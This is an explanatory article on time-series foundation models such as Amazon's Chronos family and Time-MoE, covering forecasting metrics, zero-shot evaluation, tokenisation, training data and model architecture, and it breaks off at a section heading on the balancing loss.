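# Chronos and Time-MoE: What General-Purpose Forecasting Models Can and Cannot Do on Domain Tasks

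## Forecasting, error scores and the meaning of zero-shot

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values, such as weekly hospital admissions or the hourly flow of a river, from its past values. For most of the field's history, forecasters built a model for the data at hand. Since about 2023, several research groups have instead trained large neural networks once, on hundreds of thousands or millions of series from unrelated fields, and released them for reuse on new series. Researchers call these networks time-series foundation models. Chronos, from Amazon, and Time-MoE, from a team at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, Princeton University and elsewhere, are two families of them.

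General-purpose forecasting models are appealing because a hospital or a power trader can download one and skip the training. It is less clear whether such a model's forecasts match those of a model built for hospitals or power prices. Published results often depend on whether the general model received further training on the target data and on how the comparison measured error.

### The task: tomorrow's 24 prices

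Suppose a factory manager has a record of hourly electricity prices and wants to forecast tomorrow's 24 prices, so that she can run her furnace when electricity is cheap. The past prices she gives the model are the context, and the number of steps ahead she wants, 24, is the horizon. Three weeks of hourly prices make a context of 504 values, just under the original Chronos's limit of 512. Amazon's later version, *Chronos-2*, accepts up to 8,192 values, or about eleven months, according to its model card. Unlike the original, it can therefore use prices from the previous January to forecast a cold week in mid-December.

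Prices depend on more than past prices, so a forecaster may also use covariates, which are other variables that help to predict the target. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks for comparing models, separates covariates that never change (the country) from those available only up to now (the measured output of wind farms) and those that also cover the horizon (holidays, or a weather forecast). A fair evaluation uses the weather forecast that was available when the price forecast was made. Using the next day's measured wind instead overstates the accuracy the manager would get.

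A point forecast is one number per hour, say 80 euros per megawatt-hour at 18:00. A probabilistic forecast is a range with probabilities, usually given as quantiles. The true price should stay below the 0.9 quantile nine times out of ten. Amazon's code example for Chronos-2 forecasts 24 hours of electricity prices at the quantile levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The output for 18:00 might be 55, 80 and 140 euros. The middle figure, the median, is commonly used as the point forecast.

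*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) points out that separate quantiles for each step do not show how the steps move together. This matters to a battery owner, whose profit depends on the difference between the price at 03:00 and the price at 19:00. Hourly ranges alone do not give her a range for that difference, so she needs simulated paths for the whole day.

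### Three ways to get a forecast

Traditional forecasting methods fit a separate model to each series. ARIMA, for example, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing the series with its step-to-step changes to remove any trend. Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving older observations steadily less weight. Both have few parameters, which a laptop can estimate. But each model is estimated from a single series, which provides little data if it is short.

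Many forecasters now train one neural network on a whole dataset instead, say the prices in thirty market zones, so that patterns common to the zones improve the forecast for each. DeepAR steps through a series value by value and outputs a probability distribution. TFT, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, has separate inputs for the different kinds of covariate. PatchTST cuts each series into short segments and shares one set of weights across all series, though it forecasts each series from its own history alone. Training these networks takes time and care. For the comparisons in *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) allowed these three networks up to four hours of training and trained each one three times because results vary from run to run. Most specialised models for a single field are built in one of these two older ways, with an expert choosing the inputs and structure.

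The newest approach is to apply a pretrained model without fitting any parameters to the new series. The model takes the manager's price history as context, much as a language model takes a prompt, and bases its forecast on that context and the patterns it learned from other series during training.

### Zero-shot and fine-tuned

A forecast is zero-shot when a model makes it from a series's past values without training or tuning on the dataset the series comes from. Supplying yesterday's prices as context does not count as training, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

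Researchers differ on how strictly they define "zero-shot". In the Chronos paper, Ansari and colleagues use it only for datasets that played no part in training. If Chronos had trained on earlier values from a dataset, they call the test "in-domain", even though they held back the final values for scoring. Chen and Wang require only that nobody re-estimates the parameters for the target series, and treat the contents of the pretraining data as a separate question.

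The difference matters in the running example because Amazon trained the original Chronos on data that include a four-year hourly record of Spanish electricity consumption, generation and prices. If a manager in Madrid runs Chronos untuned, the forecast is zero-shot by Chen and Wang's definition but not by the stricter one, while a forecast for a manager in Oslo probably meets both definitions.

Leakage is the presence of test data, or data closely tied to it, in a model's training. Shchur and colleagues distinguish two forms. Training on the test values directly inflates the reported accuracy. Training on the earlier part of the same series is milder, but the result is still not zero-shot. They rely on developers to declare any overlap, since nobody has a dependable way to detect it from the finished model. Training on other series that cover the test period can also leak information. Ansari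 and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, every test period should begin after the training data end, but they judged the risk minimal for their own datasets, which had little in common. That assumption would be riskier for electricity, because prices in neighbouring countries tend to rise and fall together.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on the target dataset. In the Chronos paper, this took 1,000 training steps per dataset. The software library AutoGluon supports both zero-shot use and fine-tuning of Chronos-2, according to its *Forecasting with Chronos-2*. A fine-tuned model has been trained on the same target data as a network trained from scratch on that dataset, so if it beats a specialised model, the result is not evidence for zero-shot use.

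### Scoring a point forecast

The usual baseline is seasonal naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. With a daily season, it forecasts that tomorrow's 18:00 price will equal today's. It has no parameters and takes almost no compute. The season length is a choice, and a poor choice weakens the baseline, which makes the models compared with it look better. The Chronos paper uses 24 steps for hourly data, so the forecast for Monday copies Sunday, when prices usually run lower. A season of 168 hours would copy the previous Monday.

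The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors. *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates its model with both, and they can rank forecasts differently. Suppose one forecast is off by 5 euros in each of four hours, and another is off by 2 euros in three hours and by 14 in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 5, but their MSEs are 25 and 52, because squaring makes the 14-euro error account for most of the second total. The median is the best forecast for MAE and the mean is the best for MSE, so when prices have occasional extreme spikes, the choice of score can decide which model scores better.

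Neither number travels well between datasets. An MAE of 5 is excellent for prices around 200 and poor for prices around 10. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units:

MASE = (MAE of the forecast) ÷ (MAE of seasonal naive on the past data)

If the seasonal naive forecast has missed by 10 euros on average over the past months, and the model misses tomorrow's prices by 8 euros on average, the MASE is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, where lower is better.

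A MASE of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the model is 20% better than seasonal naive on the test day, because the denominator, 10, is seasonal naive's average error on past data. If the test day is calm, seasonal naive might miss by only 6, which gives it a MASE of 0.6. Dividing the two models' scores on the same test data gives a reliable comparison. Here, 0.8 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.33, so the model's error is a third higher than seasonal naive's. MASE also becomes unreliable on series that barely change from one season to the next, because the denominator approaches zero.

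### Scoring a range

Quantile loss measures a forecast such as "the price will stay below 120 with probability 0.9". For a level q, the loss is

- q × (actual − forecast), if the actual value is higher than the forecast;
- (1 − q) × (forecast − actual), if it is not.

With q = 0.9 and a forecast of 120, the loss is 0.9 × 30 = 27 if the actual price is 150, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 if it is 100. The loss is asymmetric so that, over many days, its average is lowest when the forecast is the value that the price exceeds one time in ten. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

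The weighted quantile loss (WQL) in the Chronos paper doubles these losses, adds them up over all series and hours, divides by the sum of the absolute actual values, and averages the result over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. It approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers every level, and many papers use the two names interchangeably. Series with large values dominate WQL, so Shchur and colleagues prefer the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which divides each series's losses by its past seasonal naive error, as MASE does. Because its levels stop at 0.1 and 0.9, WQL measures little about extremes, and a manager worried about the one hour in a hundred when the price spikes will need to check the 0.99 quantile separately.

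### Averaging over many datasets

Benchmarks cover dozens of datasets and usually divide a model's error on each by the error of seasonal naive. The ordinary mean of these ratios can mislead, because which method seems better can depend on which error is the denominator. If a model has half the baseline's error on one dataset and twice its error on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.0. Their mean is 1.25, so the model seems 25% worse than seasonal naive. Dividing the baseline's error by the model's instead gives ratios of 2.0 and 0.5. The mean is again 1.25, but now seasonal naive seems 25% worse than the model.

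The geometric mean of n ratios is the nth root of their product. For ratios of 0.5 and 2.0, it is √(0.5 × 2.0) = 1, so halving and doubling cancel out whichever model is the baseline. Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued for this average in 1986, and the Chronos papers use it.

The skill score is one minus that geometric mean. A mean ratio of 0.7 gives a skill score of 30%, meaning an error 30% lower on average than seasonal naive's. Higher scores are better, and zero means no gain. Shchur and colleagues also cap each ratio between 0.01 and 100 so that one unusual dataset cannot dominate the average. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report the skill score alongside a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower error. Win rates don't measure how much lower the error is, and they can change when a model is added to the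 benchmark. Both figures give each task equal weight, so a model can score well on average and still be less accurate than an alternative on the one series that the manager cares about.

### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose that over a year model A's daily error on electricity prices averages 0.4 euros less than model B's. Forecasters use the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, to judge whether such a gap could be due to chance. They average the daily differences between the two models' errors and divide by the standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by chance if the models were equally good. If the daily difference typically strays 8 euros from its average, the standard error over 365 days is about 0.42 and the ratio is just under 1, so chance could easily explain the gap. If it typically strays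 3 euros, the ratio is about 2.5, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries. This calculation treats the days as independent, but they often are not, since one cold spell can spoil a week of forecasts. The full test widens the standard error to allow for this. Passing the test shows that the gap is probably real over that period, but the test does not measure whether 0.4 euros is large enough to matter.

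Shchur and colleagues check for chance by redrawing their 100 tasks at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the comparison between two models changes. This tests whether a ranking would hold for a different mix of datasets. The Diebold-Mariano test, by contrast, suits someone comparing two models on a single series.

### The models by date

- Chronos, March 2024. Amazon's original version turns values into tokens, the discrete units of a language model, and forecasts from the target's own past alone.
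- Time-MoE, September 2024. The largest version has 2.4 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion at a time through a mixture of experts, a set of sub-networks that take turns. It accepts up to 4,096 past values and makes point forecasts.
- Chronos-Bolt, November 2024. This faster successor, which Amazon's *Chronos-Bolt (Base)* model card describes, takes in patches, or blocks of consecutive values, and outputs quantiles for many future steps at once.
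- Chronos-2, October 2025. Amazon built in covariates of every kind. Users of the two earlier Amazon models can add covariates only through a separate regression, which captures effects within the same hour but not effects that arrive later. In October 2026 Ansari and colleagues extended the original Chronos-2 report with case studies on disease, the economy, ecosystems and rivers.

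## How Chronos turns past values into a forecast

The first Chronos treats forecasting as a language problem. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Ansari and colleagues tested whether such a model would forecast well if numbers replaced words and almost nothing else changed. They took the design of T5, a text model from Google, changed its vocabulary size and trained it from scratch on time series. Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 keep parts of T5 but no longer represent numbers as tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

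### Turning prices into tokens

Prices can take any value, while a vocabulary is a finite list, so Chronos-T5 (the original model's full name) converts the context in two steps. It first divides every value by the scale, which is the mean of the absolute values in the context:

s = (|x₁| + |x₂| + ... + |x_C|) ÷ C

Suppose the context is 80, 100 and 120 euros, far shorter than a real one. The scale is 100, so the scaled values are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Scaling lets Chronos use one vocabulary for series in the millions and series in the hundredths. Dividing by the scale, unlike subtracting an average, also keeps zeros at zero, which is useful for solar output at night or for a product that sells nothing on most days.

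The second step is rounding. Chronos-T5 spaces 4,094 bin centres evenly from −15 to 15, about 0.0073 apart, and represents each scaled value by the number of its nearest centre, which is called a token. To turn a token back into a price, the software looks up the centre and multiplies it by the scale.

| Price | Scaled value | Bin (token) | Price after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8 | 2,157 | 80.26 |
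| 100 | 1.0 | 2,184 | 100.05 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 2,211 | 119.84 |

The nearest centre to 1.2 is number 2,211, at 1.1984, so 120 euros comes back as 119.84. The rounding error is at most half the distance between centres, or 0.37 euros at this scale, which is far smaller than the typical error of a price forecast. The last bin also caps the model's forecasts at 15 times the scale, here 1,500 euros, which is a problem for some series.

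Two special tokens, one that fills gaps where values are missing and one that marks the end of the sequence, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. The network receives no dates or sampling frequency, so it has to pick up daily and weekly cycles from the order of the tokens alone.

### Predicting the next bin

T5 has two parts. The encoder converts the context tokens into vectors, and the decoder uses those vectors to produce output tokens one at a time, taking its own earlier outputs into account. For each future hour, the decoder outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one step is

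loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the correct bin)

This loss depends only on the probability given to the correct bin, so it treats the bins as unordered labels and ignores how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. Suppose the true price falls in bin 2,211. One forecast gives that bin a probability of 0.1 and puts the other 0.9 on bin 2,212, which stands for 120.57 euros. Another also gives the correct bin 0.1 but puts the rest on bin 1, which stands for −1,500 euros. Both have a loss of −log(0.1), or about 2.3, although the manager would find the first nearly perfect and the second useless.

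The network therefore has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Similar price histories recur during training with slightly different continuations, say bin 2,211 in one case and bin 2,208 in another, so the network gets the lowest average loss by spreading probability over nearby bins. Ansari and colleagues found that the trained model spreads its probability this way. They also suggest counting the correct bin's neighbours as partly correct during training, which might help where training values are sparse.

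Chronos predicts a probability for each bin of values, so its forecast can have any shape. Many probabilistic forecasters instead assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, and predict its parameters. Suppose the 13:00 price will be near 10 euros if the sun shines and near 90 if it does not. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it would centre on about 50, a price that hardly ever occurs, whereas probabilities over bins can peak at both likely prices. When Ansari and colleagues plotted forecasts for cash withdrawals, road traffic and hospital data, the shapes differed from series to series and some had several peaks. Predicting bins also let them use standard language-model software unchanged.

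### From one hour to a whole day

Chronos-T5 forecasts 24 hours by sampling one hour at a time. It draws a bin at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, then computes new probabilities for the next hour and draws again. After 24 draws, it converts the bins back to prices. Bin 2,230, for instance, becomes 1.3377 × 100, or about 134 euros. The result is one simulated day, and repeating the process produces more.

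In their tests, Ansari and colleagues drew 20 such paths per series and calculated the quantiles from them. The median for 18:00 is the middle of the 20 simulated prices for that hour. The 0.9 quantile depends on only the two or three highest, so it can change noticeably from one run to the next. More paths would make it more stable but take longer to generate. Even 20 paths of 24 hours require 480 draws, and the draws within a path must be made one after another.

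Each draw depends on the earlier draws in the same path, so a simulated day that begins with a price spike can continue the way days with spikes usually do. The battery owner needs these paths because she can subtract the 03:00 price from the 19:00 price in each one and get a range for the difference.

### The training data

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-T5 on 28 public datasets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations. The datasets cover energy, transport, weather, web traffic and other fields, sampled at intervals from five minutes to a month.

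These totals overstate the variety of the data. The hourly version of WeatherBench, a gridded record of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, has 225,280 series of about 350,600 values each. That is 79 billion observations, or 94% of the total. Daily and weekly averages of the same record add almost 4 billion more. The training procedure limits this imbalance by first choosing a dataset, each with equal probability, and then a series within it, so the three weather versions supply about 3 in 28 draws.

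The draws feed a procedure called TSMixup, which blends existing series into new ones. It picks one, two or three series, usually from different datasets, cuts them to the same length, scales each one and adds them up with random weights that sum to 1. Blending 70% taxi rides with 30% temperature, for example, might give a sharp daily cycle on top of a slow drift. TSMixup picks only one series a third of the time, so the originals remain well represented. The team generated 10 million series this way.

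The team generated another million from scratch with KernelSynth, which draws random curves from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel is a function that sets how closely the values at any two times move together. One of the kernels produces repeating patterns:

k(t, t′) = exp(−2 sin²(π |t − t′| ÷ p))

With a period p of 24 hours, values 24 hours apart have k = 1 and are identical, so curves from this kernel repeat every day. Values 12 hours apart have k = e⁻², or about 0.14, and are almost unrelated. Other kernels produce trends, smooth wandering or noise. KernelSynth randomly chooses up to five kernels and adds or multiplies them. For example, multiplying a trend kernel by a daily one gives a daily cycle that grows over time.

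During training, 90% of the series came from TSMixup and 10% from KernelSynth. Training was cheap by the standards of language models. The smallest version, with 20 million parameters, trained in under 8 hours on one eight-GPU machine for about $250. The largest, with 710 million, took 63 hours and cost about $2,070.

### Which choices made a difference

An ablation tests how much one ingredient of a model matters by changing or removing it. Ansari and colleagues ran most of their ablations on the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos and scored the results both on datasets it had trained on and on datasets new to it.

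In tests with synthetic shares from 0% to 100% of the training series, about 10% improved accuracy most consistently. Larger shares tended to reduce accuracy, probably because random curves do not cover everything that real series do. Still, a model trained only on synthetic data beat several of the baselines. TSMixup made little difference on datasets from the training collection but improved zero-shot accuracy, as one would expect if its benefit comes from added variety.

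Starting from language-model weights did not improve Chronos's forecasts. The Chronos paper compared models that started from T5 weights, trained on web text, with models that started from random weights. For the larger models, the text weights sped up early training, but the randomly initialised models reached a lower training loss. On the forecasting benchmarks, the models with text weights did about as well as the others or slightly worse. Chronos therefore uses the architecture and training method of language models, but not what T5 learned from text.

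Larger Chronos models did slightly better. On the 15 datasets used for both training and testing, the error relative to seasonal naive (in MASE) was 0.732 for the 20-million-parameter model and 0.695 for the 710-million-parameter one, a 5% reduction for 35 times as many parameters. The probabilistic scores followed model size less consistently, with the smallest model slightly ahead of the next size up. The team did not try larger models because forecasting would have become too slow.

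Accuracy also rose with longer training and with contexts of up to 1,024 values, twice the length in the released models. With longer contexts, it levelled off or fell, but the benchmarks had few series with intervals of 15 minutes or less, which are most likely to need a long history. More bins improved the point forecasts slightly but helped the probabilistic forecasts only up to a point, perhaps because very narrow bins each contain few training examples.

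### Chronos-Bolt: patches in, quantiles out

Chronos-T5 is slow because it handles one value at a time, both in the context and in the forecast. Chronos-Bolt instead gives the network one token per patch of consecutive values. With patches of 16 values, three weeks of hourly prices become 32 tokens instead of 504. It also outputs the quantiles for many future hours in a single pass, with no sampling. According to Amazon's model card, Chronos-Bolt is up to 250 times faster than original Chronos models of the same size. In the later Chronos-2 paper, Ansari and colleagues measured a median of 0.2 seconds for Chronos-Bolt to forecast 100 series on a mid-range GPU.

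The new output required a new training loss, so Chronos-Bolt trains on the quantile loss, which grows with the size of the error. If the true price is 119.84 euros, a median forecast of 120.57 gives a loss of 0.37, while a median forecast of −1,500 gives a loss of 810. The network no longer has to learn that neighbouring values are close, because the loss measures the distance directly. The context limit also rose from 512 values to 2,048. Because it does not sample, Chronos-Bolt produces no simulated paths.

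### ChronosX: covariates as an add-on

Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt take no covariates, partly because covariates vary so much between datasets. A power trader has wind forecasts and a shop has promotions, so there is no fixed set of extra inputs to train on. *ChronosX* (Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues, 2025) adds two small networks to a pretrained Chronos-T5 model. One adds information from past covariates to the vector that represents each input token. The other uses future covariates to adjust the scores that become the bin probabilities. If the forecast for tomorrow is windy, this second network can shift probability towards lower power prices.

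The add-on networks start with random weights, so they have to train on the target dataset, though the original model can stay frozen. On 18 real datasets, mostly from energy, the frozen model with the add-on had a 12% lower WQL than zero-shot Chronos. Versions of the add-on without the covariates did worse, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

Training the original model's weights along with the add-on cut the error by 83% on the simpler artificial datasets, where the covariate's effect was strong and regular. On the real datasets, the error was 17% higher than with untouched Chronos. Several of the real datasets contain only one series, which is probably too little data to adjust 46 million parameters safely.

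Unlike Chronos, ChronosX cannot be used zero-shot, as Pineda Arango and colleagues acknowledge. They suggested that a future model might infer a covariate's effect from the context, without training on the target data, and Chronos-2 does this.

### Chronos-2: preparing the input

Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the largest Chronos-T5. It uses only T5's encoder and, like Chronos-Bolt, takes in patches and outputs quantiles.

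| | Chronos-T5 | Chronos-Bolt | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | single values | patches | patches |
| Output | sampled paths | quantiles | quantiles |
| Training loss | cross-entropy | quantile loss | quantile loss |
| Longest context | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Longest horizon in training | 64 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Covariates built in | no | no | yes |

Suppose the factory manager now supplies three series: the price, the measured output of wind farms, and a wind forecast that extends through tomorrow. Chronos-2 scales each one separately. It subtracts the mean of the past values, divides by their standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear near zero and grows like a logarithm further out. If past prices have a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 20, a price of 120 euros becomes 0.88. A spike to 1,100 euros, 50 times as far from the mean,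 becomes 4.6, so it still stands out but no longer dominates the training loss. Ansari and colleagues note in their first report on the model, from October 2025, that researchers had already used this transformation to forecast electricity prices.

Each series then gets two extra rows. One gives the position of each time step relative to the start of the forecast. The other is the mask, which is 1 where a value exists and 0 where it is missing. Missing values become zeros, but an exactly average price is also zero after scaling, so the model needs the mask to tell them apart.

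Chronos-2 uses the same mask to distinguish covariates with known future values from those without. It extends every series through the forecast horizon, but only the wind forecast has values there.

| Series | Role | Values for tomorrow | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | target | zeros | 0 |
| Measured wind output | past-only covariate | zeros | 0 |
| Wind forecast | known covariate | the forecast | 1 |

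Chronos-2 next cuts the rows into patches of 16 steps, and a small network turns each patch, with its positions and its mask, into one vector. At the maximum context of 8,192 values, a series becomes 512 patches, the same number of tokens that Chronos-T5 could take in. Ansari and colleagues found that patches of 32 and 64 values were less accurate overall, and that patches of 8 did well on two benchmarks but clearly worse on the third.

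Chronos-2 works only with numbers, so it has to convert categories such as the day of the week. When there is a single target, it replaces each category with a number based on the target's past values in that category. For example, "Sunday" becomes a low number if Sunday prices have been low.

### Chronos-2: attention over time and across series

The network uses attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mixture of other vectors. Attention computes the weights by comparing the vectors, so they depend on the data in the context. Chronos-2 alternates two kinds of attention layer.

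In a time attention layer, each patch takes information only from other patches of the same series. For example, this morning's price patch can take information from the same hours yesterday and a week ago. In a group attention layer, each patch takes information only from the patches of related series that cover the same 16 hours, so this morning's price patch takes information from this morning's wind patches.

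Because the layers alternate, information can also pass from one series to another with a delay. Suppose prices tend to fall a day after the wind picks up. Time attention can carry information about yesterday's wind into today's wind patch, and the next group attention layer can carry it into today's price patch.

The user decides which series belong together by giving each one a group number. The model forecasts three series independently if they are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and together if they are all numbered 1. No information passes between groups, and the order of the series within a group makes no difference. The same network can therefore forecast a single series, several targets at once, or a target with covariates.

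The arrangement also saves memory. Moirai-1.0, an earlier pretrained forecaster, joins multiple series into one long sequence, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of series. Chronos-2's memory use grows in proportion to that number. According to the October 2025 report by Ansari and colleagues, Toto-1.0 accepts past-only covariates but not known ones, while the opposite is true of TabPFN-TS.

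After the last layer, a small network converts the vectors for tomorrow's price patches into 21 quantiles for each hour: 0.01, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 0.99. Chronos-2 then reverses the scaling. The 0.99 quantile gives the manager a direct estimate for rare price spikes. The model forecasts all the hours in one pass, and Ansari and colleagues report a median time of 0.8 seconds for 100 series on a mid-range GPU. It also runs on an ordinary laptop without a GPU.

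Like Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2 cannot simulate whole days, even when it forecasts several series together.

### How synthetic data teaches the use of covariates

Group attention lets Chronos-2 use covariates, but the model must learn how from examples. Public collections of linked series are scarce, and training on them would overlap with the benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues therefore trained the model on real series individually and generated all the linked series artificially.

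The first step is to draw separate series from four generators. One is KernelSynth, and the other three produce combinations of trend and seasonality, autoregressive series, and series that follow exponential smoothing models. A random function then links the series in one of two ways.

- Instantaneous links act within the same time step. A random matrix might make one series equal to 0.7 times the second minus 0.2 times the third, or equal to the sum of several others. A small random neural network can supply a curved relationship instead.
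- Sequential links act with a delay. The generator chooses at random which series influence which others and after how many steps, so that a rise in one might lower another three steps later. A random recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, produces more complicated delays.

During training, the team designates some series in a group as targets, some as past-only covariates and some as known covariates. The loss includes only errors on the targets.

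The training works because the links between series change from one example to the next. In one group the target might rise with the covariate, and in the next it might fall two steps after it. A fixed rule such as "wind lowers prices" would be wrong in half of the examples, so the network can reduce its loss only by inferring from each context how the target has moved with the covariate, then applying that relationship to the covariate's future values. This is called in-context learning. The network does the same with the manager's prices and wind data, although it has never trained on a real pair of linked series.

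The full training set for Chronos-2 has about 50 million real series after TSMixup, 10 million artificial single series and 12 million artificial groups of 2 to 32 series. Half of the training tasks involve linked series. The real data come from 23 sources, which now include records from large computing clusters, electricity use in buildings and more road traffic. They no longer include the Spanish electricity record that Amazon used to train the original Chronos, so a manager in Madrid who uses Chronos-2 gets closer to a true zero-shot forecast.

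Training had two stages. The first ran for 2 million steps with contexts of at most 2,048 values. The second ran for 100,000 steps and extended the maximum context to 8,192 values and the horizon to 1,024. It helped mainly on series sampled every few minutes, where a longer context covers more daily and weekly cycles.

### How much group attention and synthetic data add

Ansari and colleagues tested how much group attention helps on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, 68 of which involve several linked series or covariates. They ran the trained model once normally and once with group attention switched off, which made it forecast each target from its own past alone. Group attention raised the win rate by 10.7 percentage points and the skill score by 4.1 points.

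The win rate rose more because several strong models have similar errors, so a small improvement can reverse many head-to-head comparisons. The 4.1 points are the better measure of accuracy.

The team also retrained the model without group attention and varied the training data. They trained all the versions in the table only through the first stage, and the figures are skill scores on fev-bench.

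| Version | Point forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | 35.2% | 46.9% |
| No sequential links | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| No instantaneous links | 32.8% | 44.9% |
| Synthetic data only | 32.9% | 44.9% |
| No group attention | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| Real data only | 28.9% | 41.9% |

Retraining Chronos-2 without group attention lowered its point-forecast score by 4.1 points, in line with the result of switching that attention off. So on average, most of the model's advantage over seasonal naive comes from the target's own history, even on a benchmark rich in covariates. Covariates contribute far more on some tasks, such as forecasting river flow from rainfall.

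The model trained only on synthetic data did better than the one trained only on real data, here and on the two other benchmarks the team used. For Chronos-T5, more than about 10% synthetic data tended to hurt, but those synthetic series were single random curves that took the place of better real examples. For Chronos-2, the synthetic data are the only source of linked series. Removing the instantaneous links hurt accuracy more than removing the sequential ones. Ansari and colleagues attribute this to the many fev-bench tasks with known covariates, which mostly have an immediate effect, as a holiday does on sales.

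Group attention can also help when there are no covariates. If a retailer has 50 products with short sales histories, putting them in one group lets the model use patterns from all 50 to forecast each one. Ansari and colleagues saw the clearest gains of this kind on a benchmark of mostly short series. Their software leaves the option off by default because unrelated series can make the forecasts worse. The researchers recommend testing both settings on past data.

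Some of the limits follow from the training data. The artificial groups had at most 32 series, though the team has seen benefits with up to about 256. The model detects delayed effects best when the delay is at most about 30 steps. In hourly data that is just over a day, so if fuel costs take three weeks to affect electricity prices, Chronos-2 will probably miss the effect. The manager could switch to daily averages, which shorten the delay to 21 steps, or fine-tune the model on her own data. Chronos-2 also cannot take fixed attributes as input, such as the soil type of a river basin, and its accuracy drops when a series has fewer than about ten past values.

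## How Time-MoE turns past values into a forecast

Time-MoE has only a decoder, like the models behind chatbots, whereas Chronos-2 keeps only an encoder. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether forecasting models keep improving with size, as language models do. To limit the computation a larger model needs, they used a mixture of experts, so the network uses fewer than half of its parameters to process each value in a series.

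### One token per price

The factory manager again supplies 504 hourly prices. The software subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then reverses both steps after the forecast. With a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 20, a price of 120 becomes 1 and a spike to 1,100 becomes 50. Chronos-2 would compress that spike to 4.6, but Time-MoE leaves it at 50. The example code from Shi and colleagues does the scaling outside the model, so anyone writing their own code has to add it. The scaling fails if all the prices in the context are identical, because their standard deviation is zero.

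Each scaled price becomes one token. Chronos-T5 also has one token per value, but it rounds the value to the nearest bin. Time-MoE puts the number itself through a small learned function:

h = Swish(W × x) ⊗ (V × x)

Here x is the scaled price, W and V are lists of learned numbers (384 each in the smallest model), and ⊗ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. Swish is a smooth curve that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches a straight line for large positive ones. The result, h, is the vector that represents the price. Computing h directly from x avoids rounding errors, and the forecasts have no ceiling like the one in Chronos-T5, which is 15 times the scale.

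The drawback is the number of tokens. Three weeks of hourly prices make 504 tokens in Time-MoE and 32 in Chronos-Bolt. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so about 16 times as many tokens means roughly 250 times as many comparisons.

Shi and colleagues advise keeping the context and forecast to at most 4,096 values combined, the longest sequence they used in training. For a 720-hour forecast, that leaves room for 3,376 past hourly prices, or about 140 days.

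### A decoder that uses only the past

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the two smaller models and 36 in the largest. Each layer begins with attention, where a mask prevents each token from using later ones. The vector for Tuesday 18:00 can include information from Monday 18:00 but not from Tuesday 19:00. The network can use the distance between two tokens, but like Chronos-T5 it receives no dates.

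The mask makes training efficient. It keeps information about later values out of every vector, so the model can train on forecasts from every position in a series at once. One series of 4,096 values yields thousands of forecasts to train on, with contexts of every length.

### The router and its experts

In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward network follows attention and transforms each token's vector separately, using the same parameters for every token. Time-MoE replaces this network with nine smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router selects two of the other eight for each token.

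Let u be a token's vector after attention. The router gives expert i the score

s_i = exp(w_i · u) ÷ [exp(w_1 · u) + ... + exp(w_8 · u)]

where w_i is a list of learned numbers and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The eight scores are positive and sum to 1. The router keeps the two highest and sets the other six to zero. A separate formula gives the shared expert a weight between 0 and 1:

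g = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w_shared · u))

If a and b are the two selected experts, the output is

g × E_shared(u) + s_a × E_a(u) + s_b × E_b(u)

where E(u) is what an expert computes from the vector. The layer adds this output to u and passes the sum on to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Suppose the two highest scores for 18:00 are 0.40 and 0.25. Time-MoE multiplies the two experts' outputs directly by these scores. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (Sun, Kudrat and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the router first rescales the scores to sum to 1, which here would give 0.62 and 0.38. The difference matters when the router scores all eight experts about equally. Each score is then close to 0.125, so in Time-MoE the selected pair contributes little and the layer relies mainly on the shared expert.

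Sun and colleagues also warn that routers taken from language and vision models treat tokens as independent, which works poorly for a continuous series. This applies only partly to Time-MoE. Its router handles one token at a time, but attention has already mixed earlier prices into that token's vector. The router can therefore send a price of 120 euros in a calm week and the same price during the fall from a spike to different experts.

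Shi and colleagues plotted the router's scores on six benchmark datasets and found that different datasets activate different experts, which they interpret as specialisation. The plots show that routing varies with the data, but they do not show what any one expert has learned to do.

### The balancing loss

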